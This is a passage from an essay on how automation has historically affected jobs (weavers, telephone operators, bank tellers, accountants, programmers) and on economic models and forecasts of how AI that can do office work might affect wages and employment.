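Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Factories weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. If demand for cotton cloth responded to price as strongly as estimated for 1810, doubling productivity would more than double employment. At the much weaker response estimated for 1995, it would almost halve employment.

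Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. They depend on the shape he assumed for the range of uses. His curves fit the data closely, but many other curves would also fit 200 years of falling prices and rising sales. Foreign competition also eliminated jobs in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995. But the rise and fall in employment is clear from the head counts, which don't depend on the model.

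### Hand weavers and farm workers

Bessen counted everyone who made cloth, so his figures don't show what happened to the hand weavers. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, who write that factories quickly put handloom weavers and frame knitters out of business after 1815. Artisans had spent years learning skills that factories didn't need. Cheap cloth created many jobs, but few rewarded those skills, and the new work tending machines was simple and gruelling. Working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

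The knitters' trade had begun with a machine. Chicago Booth Review recounts that in 1589 Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for the first knitting machine because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars. Frame knitters then made a living from machines of that kind for two centuries, until factories took their work. Whether the queen's fear looked right would have depended on the period.

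As farming became more productive, it employed a smaller share of workers because demand for food barely responds to lower prices. Between the mid-nineteenth century and the early twentieth, output per hour in American corn, oats and wheat grew 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year, according to Bessen. Output per hour grew faster in cotton textiles, at 3 per cent a year, yet textile employment rose sharply while farming's share of workers fell. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2 per cent do now.

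Farm workers' children and grandchildren mostly found work in factories and later in services. The shift took more than a century, so many families could leave farming when the next generation chose other work, without anyone retraining in middle age.

### Telephone operators

Economists know far more about telephone operators, because Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed individual women through the change to dial telephones. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The dial telephone let callers make the connection themselves, since each turn of the dial moved a switch at the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross's paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, reports that operators made up about 2 per cent of working women in the United States in 1920, when AT&T was the country's largest employer.

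AT&T's local companies automated their telephone exchanges one at a time. They prepared for two or three years before each switch, which took a few minutes. The number of young women working as operators in that city then fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared about 2,800 American cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 changed over to mechanical telephone switching by 1940. AT&T made the change mainly to cope with the growing number of possible connections in large networks, and the exact timing was partly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did so only in March 1939. The economists used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women who had changed their surnames when they married.

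Ten years after their city automated its telephone exchanges, women who had been operators there were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in cities that had not automated, and few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. In a US government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them back at the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

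Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it, because growth in other jobs, mainly secretarial, typing and food service work, made up for the lost operator jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign of new work. They found no evidence that wages fell much, though wage records from the period are limited.

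The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. If employers cut office staff in the next recession, as Briggs expects, the people laid off would therefore be looking for new jobs when those jobs are hardest to find.

This upheaval is hard to see in national totals. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network grew faster than dial equipment spread. There were still 153,000 in 1940, when 60 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, and the last exchanges changed over only in 1978. But the share of operators aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 per cent in 1920 to 28 per cent in 1940. Dial equipment took over local calls, while long-distance and emergency calls still needed experienced staff. It became harder for beginners to enter the occupation long before it disappeared,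 much as young workers in AI-exposed occupations are finding fewer openings now.

### Bank tellers

Bank teller is the standard example of a job that survived automation. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that a transaction cost 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller.

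The economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes, explains that branches became cheaper to run because each needed over a third fewer tellers, and that banks opened over 40 per cent more of them in cities. Two-thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93 per cent of the original number, so the two changes nearly cancel out. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

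The rise in the number of bank tellers can't be attributed to cheaper service alone. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) points out that many states also relaxed their limits on opening branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Without that change in the law, cash machines might well have reduced the number of tellers.

The growth didn't last either. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* counts all tellers and finds a smaller fall, of nearly 30 per cent since 2010. The total was 339,200 in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13 per cent decline by 2035. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, nevertheless told an interviewer that the country has more tellers today than when the cash machine arrived.

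Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines took over one task, but customers still needed the branch for other things. With a banking app they seldom need to visit, and the number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2009. His evidence is largely the timing, and online banking had existed since the 1990s. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also cites online tools, such as mobile cheque deposits, as a reason for the decline.

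For Ruth, the accounts clerk, an agent that types in invoices is like a cash machine, because the wholesaler still has invoices and somebody has to deal with the unusual ones. If suppliers' and customers' systems settled orders directly, without invoices, the change would be more like a banking app, because most of the tasks around the invoice would go too. Garicano's strong bundles protect workers much better from the first kind of change than from the second.

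The Burning Glass Institute finds that only 4 per cent of bank tellers move into better-paid roles such as loan officer, and that advertisements for teller jobs have fallen by almost two-thirds.

### Bookkeepers and accountants

VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale on 17 October 1979. Until then, changing one figure in a paper spreadsheet could take hours of work with a pencil, an eraser and a desk calculator. VisiCalc recalculated everything at once.

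In the 35 years after the spreadsheet arrived, the United States lost 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks and gained 600,000 for accountants, according to a count by National Public Radio's Planet Money quoted in Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* An accountant explains in a radio report published by WFAE (2015) that clients began to ask what would happen if they hired more staff, lowered a price or borrowed money. Such questions used to be too expensive to ask. Unlike demand for bookkeeping, demand for advice was not limited by the size of the business.

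The clerks did not necessarily move into the 600,000 new jobs. Accountants usually need a degree, and the count doesn't show how many clerks became accountants.

Accountancy may also have stopped growing. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, the United States had 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier, and fewer people were taking the professional exam. Companies were complaining that they couldn't find enough accountants, so weak demand can't explain the decline. The article suggests that software may have helped cause the shortage.

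The table sets these cases side by side.

| Occupation | What machines took over | Employment | Time taken | What happened to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand weavers | Weaving cloth | Most workshops closed | Rapid after 1815 | Factory jobs needed little of their skill |
| US farm workers | Much of the work in the fields | About 40% of workers in 1900, under 2% now | Over a century | Later generations moved to factories and services |
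| Telephone operators | Connecting local calls | 135,000 in 1920, 182,000 in 1930, 153,000 in 1940 | Minutes in one exchange, about 60 years nationally | Many older operators stopped working or took worse jobs, and younger women became secretaries or food service workers |
| Bank tellers, after cash machines | Handing out cash | 500,000 in 1985, 527,000 in 2002 | About 25 years | Most stayed and did more selling |
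| Bank tellers, after mobile banking | The visit to the branch | Down nearly 30% since 2010 | 15 years so far | Few moved into better-paid bank jobs |
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Calculating and checking figures | Down 400,000, while accountants rose by 600,000 | About 35 years | Remaining clerks earned more |

Automation can look good or bad for workers depending on which examples are chosen. Cash machines are a famous example because the outcome surprised people. Travel agents get less attention. The United States had almost 270,000 of them in 1990, and more than four in five of those jobs have disappeared since people began to book online, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*.

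### Programming before AI

Programmers have automated their own work several times. In the early 1950s they wrote each instruction for the machine. To calculate the cost of an order, a programmer told the computer to fetch the price, multiply it by the quantity and store the result. High-level languages such as Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, let the programmer write a single line, total = price × quantity, and a program called a compiler produced the instructions.

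IBM's engineers had predicted that Fortran would nearly eliminate coding and debugging. COBOL, a business language that followed a few years later, used English words so that managers could read it. In the early 1980s James Martin, a computing consultant, published *Application Development Without Programmers*, and software companies sold tools that produced reports and data-entry screens from simple descriptions. The spreadsheet did the most to fulfil these promises, because it let millions of office workers tell a computer what to calculate without thinking of it as programming.

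Employers hired more programmers after each of these inventions. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was growing fast enough to double in under 15 years. Even in February 2026, software employment was at a record high, according to a Wall Street Journal column by Greg Ip, summarised in Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026). As programs became cheaper to write, more of them were worth writing, as with the freight company in the earlier example. Software was still at the stage shown at the top of Bessen's cloth table, when demand grew fast enough to add jobs despite automation.

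A compiler needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and writing that statement remained skilled work. A coding agent accepts a vague request and fills in the details itself, so it takes over part of the work that compilers left to people. Agents also create work for reviewers, whereas compilers are so dependable that programmers rarely check their output.

Carl Benedikt Frey, the economic historian who co-wrote the 2013 forecast about accountants, expects AI to affect programming jobs differently from earlier automation. He told Rodgers (2026), in *What Software Engineering Can Teach Us About AI*, that AI coding tools mostly automate existing tasks and create few new ones, so companies will keep some senior and managerial roles but need far fewer engineers. In the same article, Anna Brailsford, who runs Code First Girls, which trains women to code and places them with employers,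 predicts that demand for software engineers will be higher than ever by 2030. She expects them to spend their time connecting systems and reading AI-written code.

Frey's earlier estimate for accountants has not held up, and Brailsford's company depends on demand for developers. Who is right depends on whether customers still want much more software. Demand probably has more room to grow for business software than for phone apps, where it seems close to its limit. The slowdown in coder employment since 2022 could be an early sign that the industry is nearing its peak.

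### The computerisation of office work

Computers are the closest precedent for automation that spreads from one office occupation to many others. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) explained which workers gained and which lost by the tasks they did. In the paper, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, such as adding a column of figures. Nobody could write down such rules for nonroutine tasks, such as solving an unfamiliar problem or persuading someone.

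In their model computers replace people in routine tasks and make nonroutine work more valuable:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

β sets the weight of nonroutine work in output. Suppose β is one half, and an office uses 100 hours each of routine and nonroutine labour and no computers. Output is 100, and an hour of either kind of labour earns 0.50. The office then buys computers that do the work of 300 routine hours, and output doubles to 200. An hour of nonroutine work now earns 1.00, and an hour of routine work earns 0.25, because that is what it costs to have a computer do it. In the model, routine workers who are good enough at nonroutine tasks then switch to them.

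American data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model well. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. The same shift was small in the 1960s, before computers spread, and sped up in each later decade. It happened at every level of education and among both men and women, so neither rising education nor the growing number of working women explains most of it.

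The model accounts for about 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in the tasks of occupations that kept the same name, which a count of jobs by title would miss.

In the nineteenth century, office machines increased the amount of information that companies handled, which created a great many jobs for clerks. Computers later replaced some of the clerical work that this earlier technology had created, taking over much of the calculating and record-keeping of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators.

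Employment in occupations with many routine tasks has fallen substantially, but pay in them has often risen. In Autor and Thompson's research, employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent over about four decades, while their wages rose by 39 per cent. Employment of inventory clerks, however, rose by 175 per cent, while their wages fell by 13 per cent. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Scanners and stock systems took over the inventory clerks' pricing and record-keeping and left them the counting and shelving, which almost anyone could learn.

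Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018 to test whether pay follows the expertise a job still requires. They scored each task by how specialised the words in its description were, on the theory that specialised knowledge needs its own vocabulary. When an occupation's score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 per cent, and employment tended to fall. Occupations that lost tasks without a change in the expertise required tended to lose both jobs and pay.

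The pattern is less tidy than the two examples of clerks suggest. Online shopping greatly increased the number of warehouses, which must account for some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks. The 39 per cent pay rise also compares the clerks of 1980 with those of 2018, who were fewer and probably better qualified, so a typical clerk who kept her job didn't necessarily get a rise that large.

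Other office jobs grew because computers made a service cheaper. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals grew as law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence. Lawyers seem to have searched more because searches became cheaper.

### How AI agents compare with earlier machines

Like earlier machines, AI agents usually take over only part of a job. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he doesn't count telegraph operators, because other technology made the telegraph itself obsolete, and an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing.

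The pattern of who is hurt most also seems likely to carry over. Existing telephone operators lost the most, while the younger women who could no longer become operators adjusted. Young people who can't find junior office jobs today are in a similar position to those younger women, and if the pattern holds, many will find other work. Workers in Ruth's position have more to fear. AI has not yet pushed many of them out, but those who do lose their jobs will have less time to recover.

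The biggest difference is where displaced workers could go. Young women who could no longer become operators became secretaries because no machine could yet do a secretary's work. Computers took over clerks' arithmetic but left them the reconciliations. An AI agent could do Ruth's October reconciliation, the kind of expert task that accounting software left to people, so AI could lower pay in her occupation, as happened to inventory clerks.

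Autor, Levy and Murnane said in 2003 that nobody could program a computer to drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, because people can't state the rules they follow. Autor and Thompson explain that AI doesn't need the rules because it learns from examples. The need for explicit rules protected nonroutine office work from automation for 40 years, but it offers much less protection now. Older forecasts of mass unemployment often failed because the machines couldn't do the work. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, expected machines to be capable of any human work within 20 years, according to Chicago Booth Review. The failure of such forecasts is weak evidence about machines that can already do many of the tasks.

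Telephone operators also made up only 2 per cent of working women, and the rest of the economy could absorb the young women who would have replaced them. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that AI could affect a much larger share of workers, although they think few occupations today face a change as abrupt as a city's switch to dial. New work has appeared on a large scale before, if the estimate that 60 per cent of workers in 2018 held job titles unknown in 1940 is even roughly right. But as Patel's example of horses shows, new work isn't guaranteed for everyone.

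Bessen limits his forecast to ten or twenty years from 2019 because markets could become saturated and because AI might one day do whole jobs, at which point extra demand for a service would create no jobs for people. He argues that faster progress creates jobs faster when demand is elastic, so speed is not a danger in itself. But faster progress also uses up unmet demand sooner. In manufacturing, jobs and productivity grew together for a century or more before employment began to fall, according to Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019). In the cloth example, the price falls from $80 to $10 in three halvings. If the price of an office service halved every year, the hiring boom and the decline would both happen within three years.

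## When the new work would go to machines as well

Extra demand for a service creates jobs only if people do the extra work. In the past they did, because the machines that created new tasks couldn't perform them. Railways, for example, couldn't carry parcels from the station to the door. An AI that can learn any office task could learn the new ones too, perhaps before anyone had trained for them. Shumer makes this point when he says AI leaves no gap to move into, and it is the main reason to doubt that the history of automation will repeat itself.

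Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model assumes that people start out better than machines at each new task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to question this. They argue that a new job only combines old elementary steps in a new way, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, could do the new job too. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models. It consists of deciding what the result should be, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before AI models existed.

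The same applies to the wholesaler's new task of phoning suppliers whose bank details have changed. It consists of finding a number, asking a question and judging the answer. If an agent can do each step, clerks start with no advantage over it. Korinek and Suh may underestimate how hard it is to combine the steps, since agents often get individual steps right and still fail at the whole task. But agents have this weakness in old tasks too, so it doesn't give people an added advantage in new ones.

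### What happened to horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, compared workers to horses long before Patel did. In a 1983 chapter reposted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he wrote that displaced workers, like displaced horses, cannot count on finding other jobs.

Horses had survived earlier machines well. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse could pull 50 times as much by canal boat as by cart, yet demand for horses did not fall. Railways then eliminated most long-distance coaches. The number running between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Anyone judging by that record would have expected demand for horses to last.

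The internal combustion engine could replace horses in almost everything they did, but most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor. The country had 70 per cent fewer horses in 1950 than at the peak, and 85 per cent fewer in 1960. Railways had taken over part of the horses' work and created other work for them, as machines did for people in offices. AI would be like the engine if it could do the new office tasks as well.

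Leontief's forecast was wrong, at least in its timing. In 1982 he warned that computers were taking over increasingly complex white-collar work and that human labour might lose its place as the main factor of production (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). American unemployment passed 10 per cent that year but has generally been far lower since. The computers of 1982 could do only a small part of office work, so they were more like the railways, which increased the demand for horses, than the engines that later replaced them.

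More importantly, the comparison fails because, as Leontief himself wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), "human beings are not horses; they can reason." He added that they can also vote. In the later chapter, he joked that if horses had been able to vote, the United States could have kept its 20 million unemployed horses at pasture. He recommended shorter working hours and payments to top up wages. The fate of horses is therefore a reasonable guide to what employers would pay for work that machines do more cheaply, but a poor guide to how people would live, because people can own the machines or tax them.

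### When scarce computing power protects workers

Many economists answer Leontief with comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than a machine would. Even a machine that is better at everything must give up one task to do another. Joel Mokyr and two co-authors therefore called it "nonsensical" to suppose that robots could have a comparative advantage in every activity. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common version of the idea, in which AI might trade with people much as people might trade with ants.

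Suppose an agent needs a certain amount of computing power, or compute, to check as many invoices as an American clerk checks in an hour. If the clerk earns $30 an hour and a drug company would pay $40 for the same compute, it makes sense to leave the invoices to her and the compute to the drug company, even if the agent is faster and more accurate.

An example from the horse history shows the limit of this argument. In a day, a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul ten ton-miles and the horse only five, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one to the horse and rent out the tractor for ten more ton-miles.

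If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $1 a day. When tractors become common and the rate falls to 4 cents, the horse earns 40 cents a day. If keeping it costs 60 cents a day, the farmer will sell it, although its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

An employer won't pay an office worker more for an hour's work than it would cost in compute to have AI do the same work to the same standard. The limit is a little higher if someone has to check the AI's work. By Esposito and Zhang's rule, AI is cheaper once the wage exceeds the cost of compute divided by (1 − the hours of checking per hour of work).

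| Compute for an hour's work | Highest wage, no checking | Highest wage, 15 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $53.33 |
| $2 | $2 | $2.67 |

At $40 the clerk's job is safe, and she could ask for a raise. At $2, any employer who pays her more than $2.67 an hour loses money by keeping her. Few people could live on that wage, and American law doesn't allow most employers to pay it, so the job would disappear. Leontief made a similar point about farm horses. Farmers could delay buying tractors by feeding their horses less, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food.

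If AI made everything cheaper, $2.67 would buy more. But the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and that didn't save the horses. Shelter and veterinary care probably did not get much cheaper, and people's rent might not fall much either.

Compute is likely to stay expensive as long as there are valuable uses for more of it. In the example, the drug company bids $40 for compute, and the clerk's employer would have to match that to have a machine check the invoices. If companies build data centres until the best unmet use is worth only $2, the clerk still checks the invoices because of comparative advantage, but for $2 an hour.

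### If some tasks always stay too hard

Korinek and Suh's model shows when wages would rise and when they would collapse. AI can do every task up to a certain complexity, and the limit rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another. People earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as:

share of tasks automated < machines ÷ (machines + labour)

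Suppose there are ten units of machines, including computers, for every unit of labour. With 80 per cent of tasks automated, each automated task gets 12.5 units of machines (10 ÷ 0.8), but each remaining task gets only 5 units of labour (1 ÷ 0.2). Labour is scarce, so wages are high. Once 91 per cent of tasks are automated, both figures are about 11, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

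The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to this case, with a fixed number of machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2, one of the values they chose.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by 85 per cent while automation advances by only eight percentage points. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence about future wages, because wages would also have risen in a world heading for such a collapse.

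Companies would also build more machines, which would raise wages as long as some tasks still needed people. Wages would therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise for ever, at about the pace of the past century |
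| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

What happens to wages depends on whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit. If it does, AI eventually reaches it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there are always harder tasks, wages can rise for ever, provided AI doesn't automate them too quickly. With the values used in the simulations, wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking by more than 18 per cent a year.

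Nobody knows which case is true. Korinek and Suh note that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests an upper limit, but laws or customs could still reserve some tasks for people. The exact numbers in their model are not very reliable. After full automation, for example, the model's economy grows by 18 per cent a year, far faster than any large country has sustained.

When Korinek and Suh add minerals or other resources in fixed supply to their model, and these take a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start to rise again after a collapse.

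### If AI can do everything

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Daron Acemoglu, has since asked in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) what happens to workers if AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

He calls work "bottleneck" work if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy or maintaining roads. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts or customer support, is "supplementary". He concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too.

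Comparative advantage would not permanently leave one part of the bottleneck work to people and the rest to AI. Suppose only people maintained the electricity grid. AI's output would keep growing while the amount of maintenance stayed the same, and the shortage of maintenance would hold back everything else until it was worth using AI on the grid as well.

Pay then depends on how much compute a person saves:

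wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to do the worker's hardest task

If a unit of compute produces $2 of output and AI needs 20 units to do an hour of someone's work, that person earns $40 an hour. Someone whose hour of work takes one unit earns $2. In the long run the value of a unit settles at a fixed level above zero, so wages also settle above zero, while output keeps growing with compute. If output rises from 100 to 10,000 and workers' total pay doubles from 60 to 120, their share of income falls from 60 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

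People could keep doing some supplementary work forever. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most work isn't important enough to automate, but Restrepo calls it only a possibility. It isn't very reassuring, since in his model so many workers are available for these jobs that their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay would not fall below its level before AGI. If it did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and be better off. But the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, as Restrepo acknowledges. The proof also compares AGI with an earlier economy that has no computers at all, so total pay could still fall far below today's level. In Korinek and Suh's equations, wages also end where they started but far below their peak, as the table shows.

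How suddenly workers lose out depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by what models can do. If AI could do a task but compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and pay changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful but no model can do the task yet, pay can drop suddenly when a capable model arrives. SemiAnalysis found that the strongest models already cost too much for many specialist tasks, which fits the gradual path, at least for now.

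By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so together they match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. That suggests compute could stay scarce for a long time, though AI doesn't have to imitate a brain and may need far fewer operations for some tasks. For example, a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain may need the equivalent of billions.

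### Work that might stay human

Some tasks might stay with people even if AI could do them well. By Korinek and Suh's condition, with ten units of machines per unit of labour, more than 9 per cent of tasks would have to stay human to keep wages above what machines earn, and about 17 per cent to keep them at their peak. With a hundred units, about 1 per cent would keep wages above what machines earn. These figures apply only if people can't easily do without those tasks. If the work is supplementary, as Restrepo expects much of it to be, the cost of compute still limits pay.

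Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person. The work left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, exists mostly because customers want a horse. Hotels, restaurants and entertainment already employ roughly one American worker in ten, though many, such as kitchen staff, never meet a customer. If people spent a tenth of their income on services that only a person can provide, and no other work needed people, workers would receive about a tenth of all income instead of around 60 per cent. Output would have to grow sixfold before their total pay recovered.

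Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is strong. He asks who would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. The preference is probably more durable for performers and athletes, because their audiences care who is performing, but few people make a living that way.

Legal responsibility protects fewer jobs than it seems to. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may keep human judges and lawmakers, but the United States has only tens of thousands of them in a workforce of about 160 million. Many more people sign audits, prescriptions or building plans, though the law requires only their signature. If judging and signing take an accountant five hours out of 40 and machines did the rest, one accountant could sign for eight, and fewer accountants would be needed unless clients bought eight times as many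 audits. Korinek and Suh add that even keeping human judges might become hard to defend if AI became clearly fairer than they are.

Physical work could support the most jobs. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people but takes machines a great deal of computation, and a large part of the workforce already does physical work. But pay could fall as more people moved into it. If 60 workers in every 100 do physical work, the other 40 lose their office jobs and join them, and customers spend the same total on physical work, pay per worker falls by 40 per cent. Customers might spend more if AI made other things cheaper. But both papers treat physical work's protection from automation as temporary, because robots are improving too. Once robots can do the work, their cost limits pay, just as the cost of compute does in an office.

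### How soon AI could do any office task

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do any office task differ by more than 20 years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expected that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would bring an AI researcher so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. They put the chance that AI would beat the top experts at virtually all tasks, and be able to automate all white-collar work, before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

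A panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, answered a different question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, they estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. For this purpose, AGI has to:

- be commercially available;
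- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

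The wording explains little of the gap. The panel's AI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, which is easier than beating the top experts, so its date should be earlier. But it also has to be on sale and cover every occupation, and most of the panel has to be convinced. These conditions could add some years, though probably not 20.

The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The panel also answered months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. But the panel's dates for office work don't depend only on software, and AI has become better at software than at other work.

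The AI Futures Project's forecast has moved a lot in one year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. The forecast moved to 2027 in November, mainly because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. A speed-up near 1.3 times would remove much of the case for 2027.

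Neither forecast covers when office workers would lose their jobs. AI could meet the panel's definition and still cost $200 to do work that a person does in an hour for $40, and employers would then have good reason to keep hiring people.

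## The job categories now appearing

Until AI can do every office task at a price employers will pay, some of the new work it creates should go to people, and some of that work already has job titles. LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) counts about 1.3 million new AI-related jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025, and concludes that, for now, AI is creating more jobs than it replaces. Sue Duke, a LinkedIn executive, describes "a whole new category of worker" in *Struggling to remain relevant during the AI watercooler chat?* (Ahmed, 2026). But about 60 per cent of the 1.3 million jobs are for data annotators, who label and review material used to train AI models, and some of the other titles are older than LinkedIn suggests.

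The number of AI jobs depends mostly on how "AI job" is defined. All three shares in the table come from job advertisements collected by Lightcast, a labour market data company.

| What counts as an AI job | Share of advertisements |
|---|---|
| AI occupations, early 2026 | 0.3% |
| Jobs that involve building AI systems, US, 2025 | 0.8% |
| Jobs that ask for AI skills, US, 2025 | 2.8% |

The first figure comes from Hatton and Lowney's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, and the last from PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). The middle one comes from *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), for which Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to classify job advertisements by the duties they list. Only 52 per cent of advertisements for data scientists involved building AI. Assuming that the share of AI developers in each occupation matches the share in its advertisements,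 they estimate that the United States has 519,000 AI developers, or 0.3 per cent of employment. Their research centre's older method, which counted everyone in the relevant occupations, gives nearly 28 million.

### The prompt engineer

Korinek and Suh give prompt engineering as an example of a new job. Employers once advertised it as a possible six-figure profession, but PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that they increasingly treat it as one skill within a broader AI job. Hatton and Lowney find that few advertisements use that job title, and that mentions of "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" fell over one year, while demand for skills with AI agents rose by more than 280 per cent.

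The most likely explanation is that models became better at understanding ordinary requests, while more people learned to write good ones. A developer can now describe a fault in plain English and let the agent work out the rest. Hatton and Lowney compare social media, which began as a skill within marketing jobs and became the occupation of "social media manager", with email. Email was also a valuable skill once, but nearly everyone learned it and it never became a separate occupation.

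The example of prompt engineering suggests asking of every new job whether a better model would remove the need for the person. A job that makes up for a weakness in today's models may disappear when an AI company fixes that weakness, even if the job is growing fast now. Jobs that depend on something outside the model, such as a customer's undocumented procedures or a legal duty, should last longer.

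### Fitting AI into companies

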